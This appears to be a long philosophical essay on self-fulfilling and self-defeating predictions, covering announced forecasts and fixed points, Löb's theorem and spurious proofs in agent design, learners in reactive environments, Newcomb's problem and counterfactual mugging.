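Bob is still extremely easy to predict. He will act if he sees a figure below 50%, and he won't if he sees 50% or higher. The researchers can write down in advance what he would do if told any value of *p*, but no value of *p* will match what he does after seeing it. This limits what someone can correctly tell Bob, but it leaves no gap in the facts about how he would respond.

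The same is true of the woman, whatever her friend says or doesn't say. But asking what she would order "if she knew what she was going to order" assumes an impossible situation, because any correct prediction of her order would become false once she believed it.

Scriven observes that the number of predictors an agent can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options she has. If fish and lamb are the only dishes, and one friend predicts she will order fish while another predicts lamb, one of them has to be right.

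### Announcements that come true

A *fixed point* is a prediction that is still correct after the agent has heard it and reacted. If the prediction simply names one of two dishes, there are only four ways to respond. Someone who always orders the fish has one fixed point, "fish", and someone who always orders the lamb has one, "lamb". Someone who orders whichever dish she hears predicted has both. Only the contrary woman, who orders the other dish, has none.

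Her friend may do better by announcing a probability. Suppose he tells her that there is a probability *p* that she will order the fish, and that her chance of ordering it is then

*q* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

She is still contrary, though less extreme. If he says that she is certain to order the fish, her chance of ordering it is only 0.4, and if he says that she is certain not to, it is 0.9. To find an announcement that comes true, we set *q* equal to *p*:

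*p* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, so 1.5*p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.6

If he tells her 0.6, her chance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, as he said. He could also find this figure by repeatedly correcting his prediction. Starting from 0.9, he works out that announcing it would make her chance 0.45, announcing 0.45 would make it 0.675, and announcing 0.675 would make it about 0.56. The figures converge on 0.6.

At least one fixed point exists whenever *q* is a *continuous* function of *p*, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, so the result doesn't depend on this particular formula. Since *q* can't be below *p* when *p* = 0 or above *p* when *p* = 1, *q* − *p* starts at zero or more and ends at zero or less. Without a jump, it must equal zero somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of options, where the friend announces a probability for each dish on the menu.

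Bob can prove any announcement wrong because his response is discontinuous. His chance of acting is 1 for every *p* below 0.5 and 0 for every *p* from 0.5 up, so it never equals *p*. *Fixed points and free will* suggests that this could give us a test for free will in Caplan's sense. Someone who believes in that kind of free will presumably thinks that a person can always defy the announcement, which requires a discontinuous response. But physics doesn't seem to contain true discontinuities. Even a transistor, which we think of as being on or off, changes smoothly when we look closely enough. If people's responses are also continuous, there is always some announcement that they can't prove wrong.

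Caplan could reply that he asked for a definite prediction about his arm and that this is a different challenge, as one commenter on the essay says. The theorem is also weaker than it seems. Imagine a smoother Bob whose chance of acting is 1 up to *p* = 0.49, falls steadily to 0 at *p* = 0.51, and stays there. His response is continuous, and its fixed point is 0.5, so the only correct prediction anyone can give him is that he is as likely to act as not. The announcement must also be very precise, because if it is 0.495 instead of 0.5, his chance of acting is 0.75. Another commenter objects that no finite machine can read an exact probability. The essay's author answers that small reading errors only shift the result slightly, which is true of the woman with the gentle formula but not of the smoother Bob.

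All of this assumes that *q* is a real chance. If the woman's choice has no objective probability, as Buchak thought possible for free acts, the announced figure has nothing to match. This matters less for forecasts about a large group, because *p* can then be the proportion of people who will do something.

### Published forecasts

Herbert Simon applied the same mathematics to elections in 1954. Polls can draw voters towards the likely winner (the *bandwagon* effect) or the likely loser (the *underdog* effect). Simon argued that if the vote depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one possible forecast would still be correct after voters react to it.

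For example, suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but would lose 0.4 points for every point by which a published forecast puts him above 50%. If the published forecast is 60%, the candidate gets 56%. A forecast *p* is correct if *p* = 0.6 − 0.4(*p* − 0.5), which gives about 57.1%.

In the same year, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about markets. Farmers who read that potatoes will be expensive plant more of them, and the extra potatoes bring the price down. If the price equals $12 minus half the published forecast, a forecast of $8 comes true. They concluded that if an economist can correctly predict the price in private, a correct public prediction also exists, provided the price responds continuously to the forecast and stays within limits.

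Scriven doubted that voters respond continuously. The most important part of a forecast is often who will win, and this changes at exactly 50%. Suppose a candidate would get 55%, but a tenth of all voters support him only until they read that he will win. He then gets 45% after any forecast above 50% and 55% after any other, so no forecast can be right. If only 3% of voters felt this way, a forecast of 52% would still come true. Scriven added that the pollster succeeds only by knowing how the voters would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one, which the voters themselves don't know. A single rich voter who found out both could set out to spoil the forecast.

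In a large electorate, it hardly matters that voters come in whole numbers and the result therefore can't vary continuously. Even if each voter switches abruptly, they will usually switch at different figures, so the total changes in tiny steps. Scriven's case is different because many voters switch at the same figure. A single person choosing between two dishes is like an electorate of one, so the whole result changes when that person switches.

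### When more than one forecast would come true

There can also be several predictions that would each come true if announced. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share *p* of a bank's customers who will withdraw their savings this week. If *p* is 0.3 or less, only the 10% who need the money withdraw it. If *p* is 0.7 or more, 90% panic and withdraw. In between, the share that withdraws is 2*p* − 0.5. The fixed points, where the forecast comes true, are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable, since a forecast of 0.52 would produce 0.54, and correcting the forecast to 0.54 would produce 0.58. The other two are stable, and the newspaper would be right whichever of them it published.

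A newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either of these forecasts, even though one of them would destroy the bank. Ismael describes the extreme case, in which someone asks an oracle, "What answer are you about to display?" Whatever the oracle displays will be correct, so it can display whichever answer has the effects it prefers. She thinks our own decisions are similar, which is close to Joyce's view that an agent's beliefs about her own choice are self-fulfilling.

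A forecaster who can choose among fixed points therefore has some control over the people in the forecast. One commenter on *Fixed points and free will* imagines a predictor that searches possible sentences for one that will make you do what it says. The commenter thinks this would look more like coercion than prediction, and compares it to predicting what someone will do while holding them at gunpoint. The comparison is too strong for the newspaper, which doesn't threaten anyone. But the newspaper couldn't defend a forecast of 90% as a mere report of what the customers were going to do, because most of them would have left their money where it was if the published forecast had been 10%.

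## When an algorithm uses predictions of its own output

The newspaper and the friend in the restaurant make forecasts about other people. An agent can also forecast its own choice and use that forecast to choose. Levi and Spohn thought that option credences had no proper role in a decision, but it is easy to write a program that uses them, and we can then work out what the program does.

### The five-and-ten problem

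An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give it a program that looks sensible. The program has access to its own code and to the rules, which pay it whatever it takes:

```
spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form
    "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y"
if the search finds one where x is greater than y, take $5
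otherwise, take $10
```

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes $5, even though we would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to take $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can prove ordinary facts about arithmetic. One might expect such a system to be able to prove, for any statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb showed that it can prove this only if it can also prove P itself. His argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if S is provable, then P is true":

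1. Assume the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
2. If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable. Putting this together with S, it can prove P.
3. So, by the assumption, if S is provable, then P is true.
4. This is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
5. S is therefore provable, and it follows that P is true. The system can carry out all of these steps, so it has proved P.

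The theorem is a problem for models of agents that reason about their own beliefs. Many logics of knowledge include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent knows this principle and can form sentences like S, Löb's argument lets it "know" any statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logics of belief also become inconsistent, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

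In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". The argument is then:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The search finds a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10. The second half of P is a material conditional whose first part is false, so it is true as well.
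5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by studying its own code.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, and P is true, but only because the agent acts on the proof. More time to think doesn't help, because the agent makes the mistake only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

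A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to the use of a logical "if" where the agent needs a counterfactual one. That seems right, and in this case the counterfactual is easy to supply, since we could let the agent ask what the rules would pay any program that took the $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains in *UDT with Known Search Order* that researchers don't stop there because they want agents that can use logic to recognize copies of themselves. Such an agent has to reason about what follows from its own program returning one answer or another.

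### How the order of the search matters

The program above treats the two bills differently, since it takes $5 if it finds a proof and $10 if it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant consider a fairer program that looks for any proof about what each bill would pay and then takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes $10, because it is easy to prove that taking $10 pays $10. But spurious proofs can be short too. If we replace the rules with more complicated ones that always pay the same amounts, the genuine proof gets longer and the spurious one hardly changes, so the program may find the spurious one first.

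Benson-Tilsen works out how the order matters for an idealized agent that can tell at once whether any statement is provable. For each bill, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff, or the $10 if they are equal. Suppose it tries $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the $10, it could prove any payoff for taking it, so it would record $0 for the $10 bill and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't take the $10, so it takes the $5.

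Suppose the agent tries the $10 payoff first for both bills. It can prove that the $10 bill pays $10, so it records this and takes that bill. The two agents have the same goal and information, and differ only in the order in which they check statements. Benson-Tilsen proves that trying the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are.

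### Keeping the agent uncertain about its choice

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule with a similar effect. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take a certain action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so if the agent's logic proves only truths, no such proof exists and the agent never takes an action because of this rule. The rule, known as *playing chicken with the universe*, prevents the agent from knowing its choice beforehand, so Rabinowicz's weak thesis about self-prediction is true of this agent by design.

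Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might not keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also protects only an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the same method to find the best option for a program that can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but always chooses Low. One can prove that this program doesn't choose Medium, and therefore also that if it chooses Medium, it earns 3, so the method may recommend Medium.

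Demski and Garrabrant argue that the uncertainty any real agent has about its own hardware isn't enough to solve this, because an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. A better remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action at random with a small probability, called epsilon. An agent that faces the problem many times will then sometimes take the $10 and observe the result. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about the rest.

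Exploration also has drawbacks. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that even a rare bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. More importantly, doing something at random can have different results from doing it deliberately. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or forgives it as a one-off. But if the agent learns from this that stealing is beneficial, the interviewer will see from its code that it would steal and won't hire it.

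One reader of *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration "a hack". The reader thinks an agent should need only the natural uncertainty of someone who hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any option. That describes an undecided person much better than a random number generator does. But the reader only suggests that the idea is worth formalizing, and an agent that has proved what it will do no longer has this uncertainty.

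### Troll Bridge

The essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where playing chicken causes the agent to choose badly. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", an outcome worth −10.

The agent assigns probabilities to its actions and is certain of everything it can prove. If it gives an action probability 0, it takes that action immediately, which is the chicken rule again. Otherwise, it does whatever has the higher expected value, and wades if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent can then reason as follows:

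1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross. I would be certain that crossing is worth −10 and wading 0, so I can't be crossing for its expected value.
3. So I must be crossing because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10.

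The agent therefore wades, although the troll would have left it alone if it had crossed to get the 10. Caution doesn't explain this choice, since the argument also works if the explosion loses the agent only a millionth of a unit.

One reader of the essay finds the reasoning sane, at least for an agent that acts only on proofs. If such an agent crossed, it would have proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so it should not cross. The essay grants that refusing is understandable in that case, but objects to the reasoning. A chess player considering a move shouldn't start by assuming that she would have to be mad to play it, or she may reject a good move only because she never plays it. The objection is stronger against the agent that uses probabilities, which should be able to assign a small probability to its logic being faulty and cross anyway.

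Exploration doesn't help the agent, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason. The essay claims, without giving the proof, that one kind of learning agent might cross safely for a long time, then discover the argument against crossing and stop.

*Troll Bridge* concludes that we are in a catch-22, because agents need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes this new argument possible. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions two ways out. The agent could be less strict about believing what it can prove, or it could judge its options by a separate notion of counterfactual. The second option requires an account of what would happen if the agent acted differently, which is what the proofs were supposed to provide. Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This is at least possible, but it leaves open which agent to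 imagine, as does Taylor's proposal to let the code depend on the policy.

### Programs that consult forecasts of themselves

A *logical inductor* is a procedure that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about what a program will output, and improves them as it runs. It works like a betting market. Simple trading programs buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, and a ticket's price is the probability the inductor assigns to the statement. The inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If its prices for a long series of statements were repeatedly wrong in a way that a simple program could detect, a trader could make such profits by betting against them.

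Garrabrant has used logical inductors to write programs that run repeatedly, each time consulting the current probability that they will go left or right on that run. The first program goes left if its probability of going left is below ½, and otherwise goes right. The predictions must eventually stay close to ½, because if the probability kept rising above 0.6, a trader could wait for those runs, bet on right, and win every time. So the program acts like a fair coin, although nothing in it is random. It is a machine version of Askell's rebel, Bob, but over many runs no simple trader can improve on a prediction of ½. But the program may still go left many times in a row, and the overall share of lefts need only keep returning close to ½.

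If we replace ½ in the program with 0.7, the probability settles at 0.7 for the same reason. For an observer who can't predict the program better than the inductor can, it then has a 70% chance of going left. But each run is completely determined, so the 70% measures only confidence, as it did for the accountant's client.

Garrabrant's third program plays a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The program uses the inductor's probability of winning for each direction and picks the direction with the higher one. If the inductor gives 1 for left and ½ for right, the program goes left and wins. But if the inductor gives 0 for left and ½ for right, the program always goes right, wins half the time, and never makes the move that would show the figure for left is wrong. This is the five-and-ten problem with probabilities in place of proofs. *Two Major Obstacles*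 describes how one rich trader could keep such a mistake going. The trader bets heavily that the better option would turn out badly, in bets that are called off if the program doesn't take that option. The program never takes it, so the trader never loses money. Garrabrant says what the program settles on depends on which logical inductor it uses.

The fourth program adds exploration. If the probability of going left is below 0.01, it goes left, and if the probability of going right is below 0.01, it goes right. Otherwise, it picks whichever is more likely to win. The program can no longer ignore an option forever, so the inductor learns that left always wins, and the program settles on going left about 99% of the time. It goes right on the remaining runs and loses half of those. Garrabrant calls the extra rule "pretty awful". Exploration can become rarer over time, but not on a simple fixed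 schedule, because a trader could then make its misleading bets only on a sparse set of runs where the program never explores.

The last program keeps the exploration but no longer compares the two options. It asks, "Given that I won, how likely is it that I went left?" and then goes left with that probability. If *q* is the predicted probability of going left, the answer is

*q* / (*q* + ½(1 − *q*)) = 2*q* / (1 + *q*)

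Starting from *q* = ½, repeating this calculation gives 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on, approaching 1. A prediction *q* is self-consistent if it equals 2*q* / (1 + *q*), which happens only when *q* is 0 or 1. If the program never went left, all its wins would come from going right, so it would keep going right. Exploration rules this out, and the program ends up behaving like the fourth program, although it never calculates which option is better.

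### When the code leaves several answers open

The code of Garrabrant's third program leaves more than one answer open, because two predictions would each be stable if the inductor made them, and the code doesn't determine which one it makes. *On decision-prediction fixed points* compares this to self-confidence. Someone who believes she can improve will work at it and improve, while someone who believes she can't won't try, so each belief comes true. The essay recommends choosing the most productive of these beliefs. But a program can't choose between predictions without information about what would follow from each, and the false prediction in the third program is about exactly that.

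The procedure that predicts an algorithm's output can determine what that output is. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies with enough power to find proofs always cooperate with each other, even though mutual refusal seems equally consistent. This is because they can prove that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate, and by Löb's theorem it follows that their cooperation is provable.

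This qualifies the view that an agent's decision procedure settles what the agent would do. Curley's program didn't consult any forecast. If it had a line that accepted the bribe whenever he expected to accept it, we couldn't tell Smedes what he would do for $20,000 just by reading the code. We would also need to know how Curley forms his expectations, and perhaps the order in which he considers the possibilities. Someone who holds the view can fairly reply that all of this is part of Curley's procedure, but the procedure then includes much more than the rule he would give if asked how he decides. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* sets a stricter standard, under which an agent handles a problem well only if it does well under every self-consistent prediction.

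### Learners in surroundings that react to them

Many programs that learn by trial and error never predict their own output, but people may predict it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Drivers who know that these cars nearly always give way will cut in front of them more often. What a car gains by giving way today then depends partly on its policy, meaning the probability with which it chooses each action.

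Suppose a car holds its ground with probability *p*, and other drivers know this. On average, holding its ground is worth 10*p* and giving way is worth 10*p* + 5. A car that always holds its ground (*p* = 1) gets 10, and one that always gives way (*p* = 0) gets 5. But whatever *p* is, giving way on a particular day is worth 5 more than holding its ground.

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward from each action, update those estimates from experience, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate as it does, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the learner still takes is among the best available, given that it has that policy. The car's only ratifiable policy is always to give way, so a learner whose estimates become accurate can't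 settle on the policy that would earn it 10. A learner that stops exploring could get stuck on either action, because it would have no accurate estimate of the other.

Bell and colleagues use a theorem related to Brouwer's to show that a ratifiable policy always exists if the surroundings respond to the policy without sudden jumps. But the learner may never reach one. In their version of "Death in Damascus", a traveler gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, and Death knows the traveler's policy. The only ratifiable policy is to go to each town half the time. A learner that goes to the town with the higher estimated reward, apart from rare exploration, can't do this. While Damascus has the higher estimate, the learner nearly always goes there and meets Death, so the estimate falls until Aleppo's is higher. The same thing then happens in Aleppo, and the learner never stops switching.

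A smoother rule, called *softmax*, gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues simulated softmax learners in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns a reward of 5. The learners reliably settled on going to Aleppo with probability two thirds, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also prove that softmax learners of this kind almost surely never settle in a certain problem with three actions. The only ratifiable policy there is to choose each action with probability one third, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it.

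While the agent is learning, "What would this agent do?" has an answer only for a particular moment. If the traveler's estimate for Damascus is higher than its estimate for Aleppo today, it would go to Damascus today, unless it happened to explore. After another thousand trips, the answer could be Aleppo, and that answer wouldn't be final either, because the agent never finishes learning.

Even the learner's long-run averages may not settle. Bell and colleagues prove that if they do, any actions that the learner keeps taking a fixed share of the time must give equal rewards when it takes them consistently. The two towns meet this condition, since always going to either one gives a reward of 0. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss takes away ten times as many points as a win adds, and the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does, simulated learners went through longer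 and longer stretches of favoring one move. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the averages never settle in this game. We would need such a learner's record for its first 999 turns, including every move it made at random, to say what it would play on its thousandth.

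## What predictors can know about an undecided player

Other drivers can learn how a self-driving car behaves by watching it for long enough. It is less clear what evidence a predictor could use when a person has never faced a choice and hasn't made up her mind. Many decision problems assume that such predictions are possible, including the best-known, Newcomb's problem, which has divided philosophers since 1969.

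### Newcomb's problem

A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*). A predictor has already examined her. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would one-box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would two-box. She knows all of this except what he predicted. She had no time to think until now, so he may have had to predict the result of deliberation that she hadn't yet done.

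Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing. Her choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and whatever is in it, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. *Evidential decision theory* instead ranks each option by how well she should expect to do, given that she takes it. Suppose the prediction is right with probability *R* whichever option she takes. One-boxing is then worth

1,000,000*R*

and two-boxing is worth

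1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *R*)

so one-boxing comes out ahead whenever *R* is above 0.5005. At *R* = 0.9, it is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth $101,000.

The two theories therefore disagree even if the predictor is barely better than chance. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that someone with plenty of money and few scruples could build a good enough predictor today, and that players should two-box in any such realistic version. Robert Nozick, who first discussed the problem in print, presumed that everyone would two-box if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal suspects that many people would still take one box.

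### Why accuracy is not enough

The evidential calculation assumes that the prediction is right with probability *R* given each act, which is a stronger condition than being right with probability *R* overall. Suppose a player has a 0.9 chance of one-boxing and the predictor always predicts "one box", so he is right 90% of the time. The opaque box is then full whatever she does, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000, two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and even an evidential decision theorist should tell her to take both boxes.

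To see what matters, let *r*₁ be the probability that the prediction is right if she one-boxes, and *r*₂ the probability that it is right if she two-boxes. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*r*₁ and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *r*₂), so one-boxing is better only if

*r*₁ + *r*₂ > 1.001

In the example, *r*₁ is 1 and *r*₂ is 0, so their sum falls just short. The condition doesn't include the 90% figure. According to Neal, Levi argued in 1975 that the problem has no determinate solution if we know only that the predictor is usually right. Neal replies that it is natural to read the problem as requiring accuracy for both acts.

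That is a fair reading of the puzzle, but it requires a lot of the predictor if the player's choice is open. If the facts beforehand settle only that she has a 0.9 chance of one-boxing, he can do no better than predict one-boxing every time, and he will be wrong whenever she two-boxes.

The predictor can do better with a mixed population. In an example of Neal's, half the players decide to use a random device that makes them one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half decide to use one that makes them one-box with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart predicts one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second. Of the players who one-box, 80% come from the first group, and of those who two-box, 80% come from the second, so he is right 80% of the time for each act. But a player who knows that her probability of one-boxing is 0.8 can work out that her box is full,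 and for her the correlation between act and prediction disappears. It would also disappear if she learned of a 0.8 chance another way, such as from a reliable brain scan. The evidential argument for one-boxing therefore relies on the predictor knowing something about her that she doesn't know.

Neal makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the player knows, including that she initially leans towards one box, should change how likely the prediction is to be right given each act. Some well-known stories don't meet this condition. In one by Viger, Hefer and Viger, a game-show oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time, and she asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that if the contestant knows how philosophy students usually choose, she can tell that the box is empty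 before she decides.

Suppose instead that she has just started her degree and has no idea how her fellow students choose. If she considers herself typical of them, her own choice is evidence of what most of them do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. If she used to be a military intelligence officer and thinks this makes her unusual, Cassandra's success with other students may be weak evidence about her own box.

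Cassandra needs to know only how philosophy students have chosen in the past, not any fact about what this woman would do. Modest predictions like this are compatible with all four views about unsettled responses, including the view that there is no fact about an open choice until someone makes it.

Neal thinks that nearly perfect predictions would require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts. The player then could not tell whether she was real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so Neal concludes that even causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

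Spohn suggests another basis for prediction. According to Neal, Spohn holds that the player made her decision before the prediction, even if she had never heard of the problem, because thinking about it only reveals a view already latent in her. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a very different one. Spohn could answer that her tendency to reconsider was latent too. That answer would be reasonable if her deliberation works like the accountant's, but if her choice is open in Adams's sense, nothing latent in her determines it.

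### Whether the prediction would have been different

Suppose the player one-boxes and finds the million. Would the million still have been there if she had taken both boxes? *Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) traces the disagreement about Newcomb's problem to two assumptions about what varies with a free choice.

Under *independent free choice*, only what her choice could have caused would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. The prediction was already made, so if she had taken both boxes, it would have been the same, and wrong, and she would have left with $1,001,000. Under *contingent free choice*, she is free if she takes both boxes in some possible world, even one with a different past. If the predictor is also right in every possible world, then had she taken both boxes, he would have foreseen it and she would have left with $1,000. Craig relied on the same idea when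 he gave free agents counterfactual power over the past. Fourny insists that this involves no influence backwards in time, because one thing can depend counterfactually on another without being its effect.

Fourny considers both ways of reasoning rational. In his version of the problem, the predictor has been right in all of his first 1,000 games. But we can't tell from this record which assumption to make, because both fit it equally well. It contains only the choices people made and the predictions that went with them.

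How the predictor works is a better guide. If the philosophy student had taken one box, she would still have been a philosophy student, so Cassandra would have made the same prediction. The assumption that the prediction is independent of the choice seems right there, but it is less plausible if the predictor runs the player's own decision procedure. When Yudkowsky and Soares's agent imagines switching from one box to two, it also imagines the prediction changing to match. Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the procedure's output acts as a common cause of the choice and the prediction.

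If an undecided player's procedure is fixed and in fact returns something else, supposing that it returns "one box" seems to mean supposing something impossible. Kocurek replies that most people have no idea which procedure they use. For all the player knows, hers does return "one box", so she can suppose that it does without supposing anything impossible. The difficulty remains for an agent that is certain of its own source code.

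If both boxes are transparent, the predictor has to consider how the player would react to what she sees in them. Neal notes that the predictor can't be right about someone who takes both boxes when she sees the million and only the empty box when she doesn't. He will be right about someone who does the reverse, whatever he predicts. In the terms used for announced forecasts, the first player has no fixed point and the second has two. Causal and evidential decision theorists both advise a player who sees the million to take both boxes. Under the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, she should leave the $1,000, because a predictor who expected her to take it would probably not have put the million there.

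### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov devised a problem in which the player's reward depends on a choice that she never gets to make. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have handed over the $100 on tails. A policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

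on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But when Omega asks for the money, the player knows that the coin landed tails and that she will get nothing for paying. The problem is called *counterfactual mugging*.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows her habits, then states his probability *p* that it is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. If she shows only her low cards, she loses nothing on them, but Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says ½ and she loses 25 cents. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents, and she benefits from the policy only when she draws a high card.

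In Newcomb's problem, the player's eventual choice shows whether the prediction was right. In counterfactual mugging, she chooses only on tails, when no money depends on the prediction. On heads, money does depend on it, but she is never asked to choose. Omega could still build a record by writing down a prediction before each toss and checking it whenever the coin landed tails. Since the coin is fair, a perfect record on tails would be a good reason to trust the predictions on heads too, provided there is a fact about what the player would have chosen.

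If there is always a fact about what an agent would do, Omega simply knows whether the player would have paid, as Molina's God would. A player whose coin lands heads then gains or loses $10,000 because of a fact she did nothing to bring about.

If there is no fact about what an undecided player would do, it isn't true that she would have paid, and an Omega who keeps strictly to the rule gives her nothing on heads. She may still lose $100 on tails, so she would be better off never meeting Omega. If it is instead indeterminate whether she would have paid, the rule doesn't determine what Omega should do. On this view, only players whose character or decision procedure already settles that they would pay can expect the $4,950.

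On the middle view, Omega can know only the chance *p* that she would pay, so we have to rewrite the rule that rewards her "only if she would have paid", and that wording doesn't determine the new rule. Neal mentions that Aaronson has the predictor in Newcomb's problem fill the box with a probability equal to the player's probability of one-boxing. If Omega likewise gives her the $10,000 with probability *p*, she can expect 4,950*p*, which is $3,465 when *p* is 0.7. Omega could instead reward everyone whose chance of paying is above ½. A player with a chance of 0.7 would then average 5,000 − 35 = $4,965, slightly more than the $4,950 for a player who is certain to pay.

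If the player's decision procedure determines the answer, Omega runs the procedure on the input "the coin landed tails and Omega is asking for $100". The player never receives that input when the coin lands heads, but the procedure still has an output for it, so this counterfactual passes Demski's test.

However, running the procedure may change the problem. If Omega has to simulate the player's thoughts in full, a simulated player actually gives the response that Omega uses to decide whether to pay. Neal's point about Newcomb's problem then seems to carry over. A player who hears the request can't tell whether the coin really landed tails or she is a simulation that Omega is running because it landed heads. If she finds these equally likely, and cares about the real player's money either way, paying is worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = $4,950 even after she hears the request.

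A policy of paying is also worth less if the player might meet other predictors. Suppose a rival of Omega's gives $10,000, with no coin toss, to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the player has probability *m* of meeting the rival and otherwise meets Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *m*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*m*. Paying is better only if *m* is below about 0.33. So even someone who judges policies by their average results needs a view about which predictors she is likely to meet before she can say whether to pay.

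Another variant replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi, which the player hasn't calculated. An odd digit counts as heads and an even one as tails. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the player would have done if it had been even, though it is mathematically impossible for that digit to be even. Omega can run the player's procedure on the message "the digit is even", but if the procedure checks the digit, the result will contradict the message. Taylor set apart cases like this, in which the observation is itself a logical fact.

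### A player who had never considered it

It is widely agreed that a player who hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss should commit herself to paying if she can. The hard case is a player who first hears of it when Omega asks for the $100.

One argument is that she should pay because she would have committed to paying if she had thought about it. But that is also a claim about what she would have decided in a situation that never arose, and it may be as unsettled as the response Omega is trying to predict. Under *updateless decision theory*, agents should follow the policy that looked best before they learned which situation they were in. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, and this player didn't foresee Omega.

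Even if we knew what she would have promised, it isn't obvious why a promise she never made should bind her. Higher stakes make the objection easier to feel. Suppose Omega asks to cut off her hand when a coin lands tails, and would have saved her life on heads if she would have agreed to lose her hand on tails. This might look like a good bargain before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, only her hand is in danger.

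Demski answers that agents face many decisions and learn from them. He thinks anything an agent does is reasonable if it has learned nothing, so its refusal to pay isn't evidence of what is rational. But an agent that understands the problem and trusts Omega must have learned a good deal, including how to reason about such cases. It may refuse a few times before it learns that paying does better on average, and Demski would count those refusals as ordinary learning mistakes.

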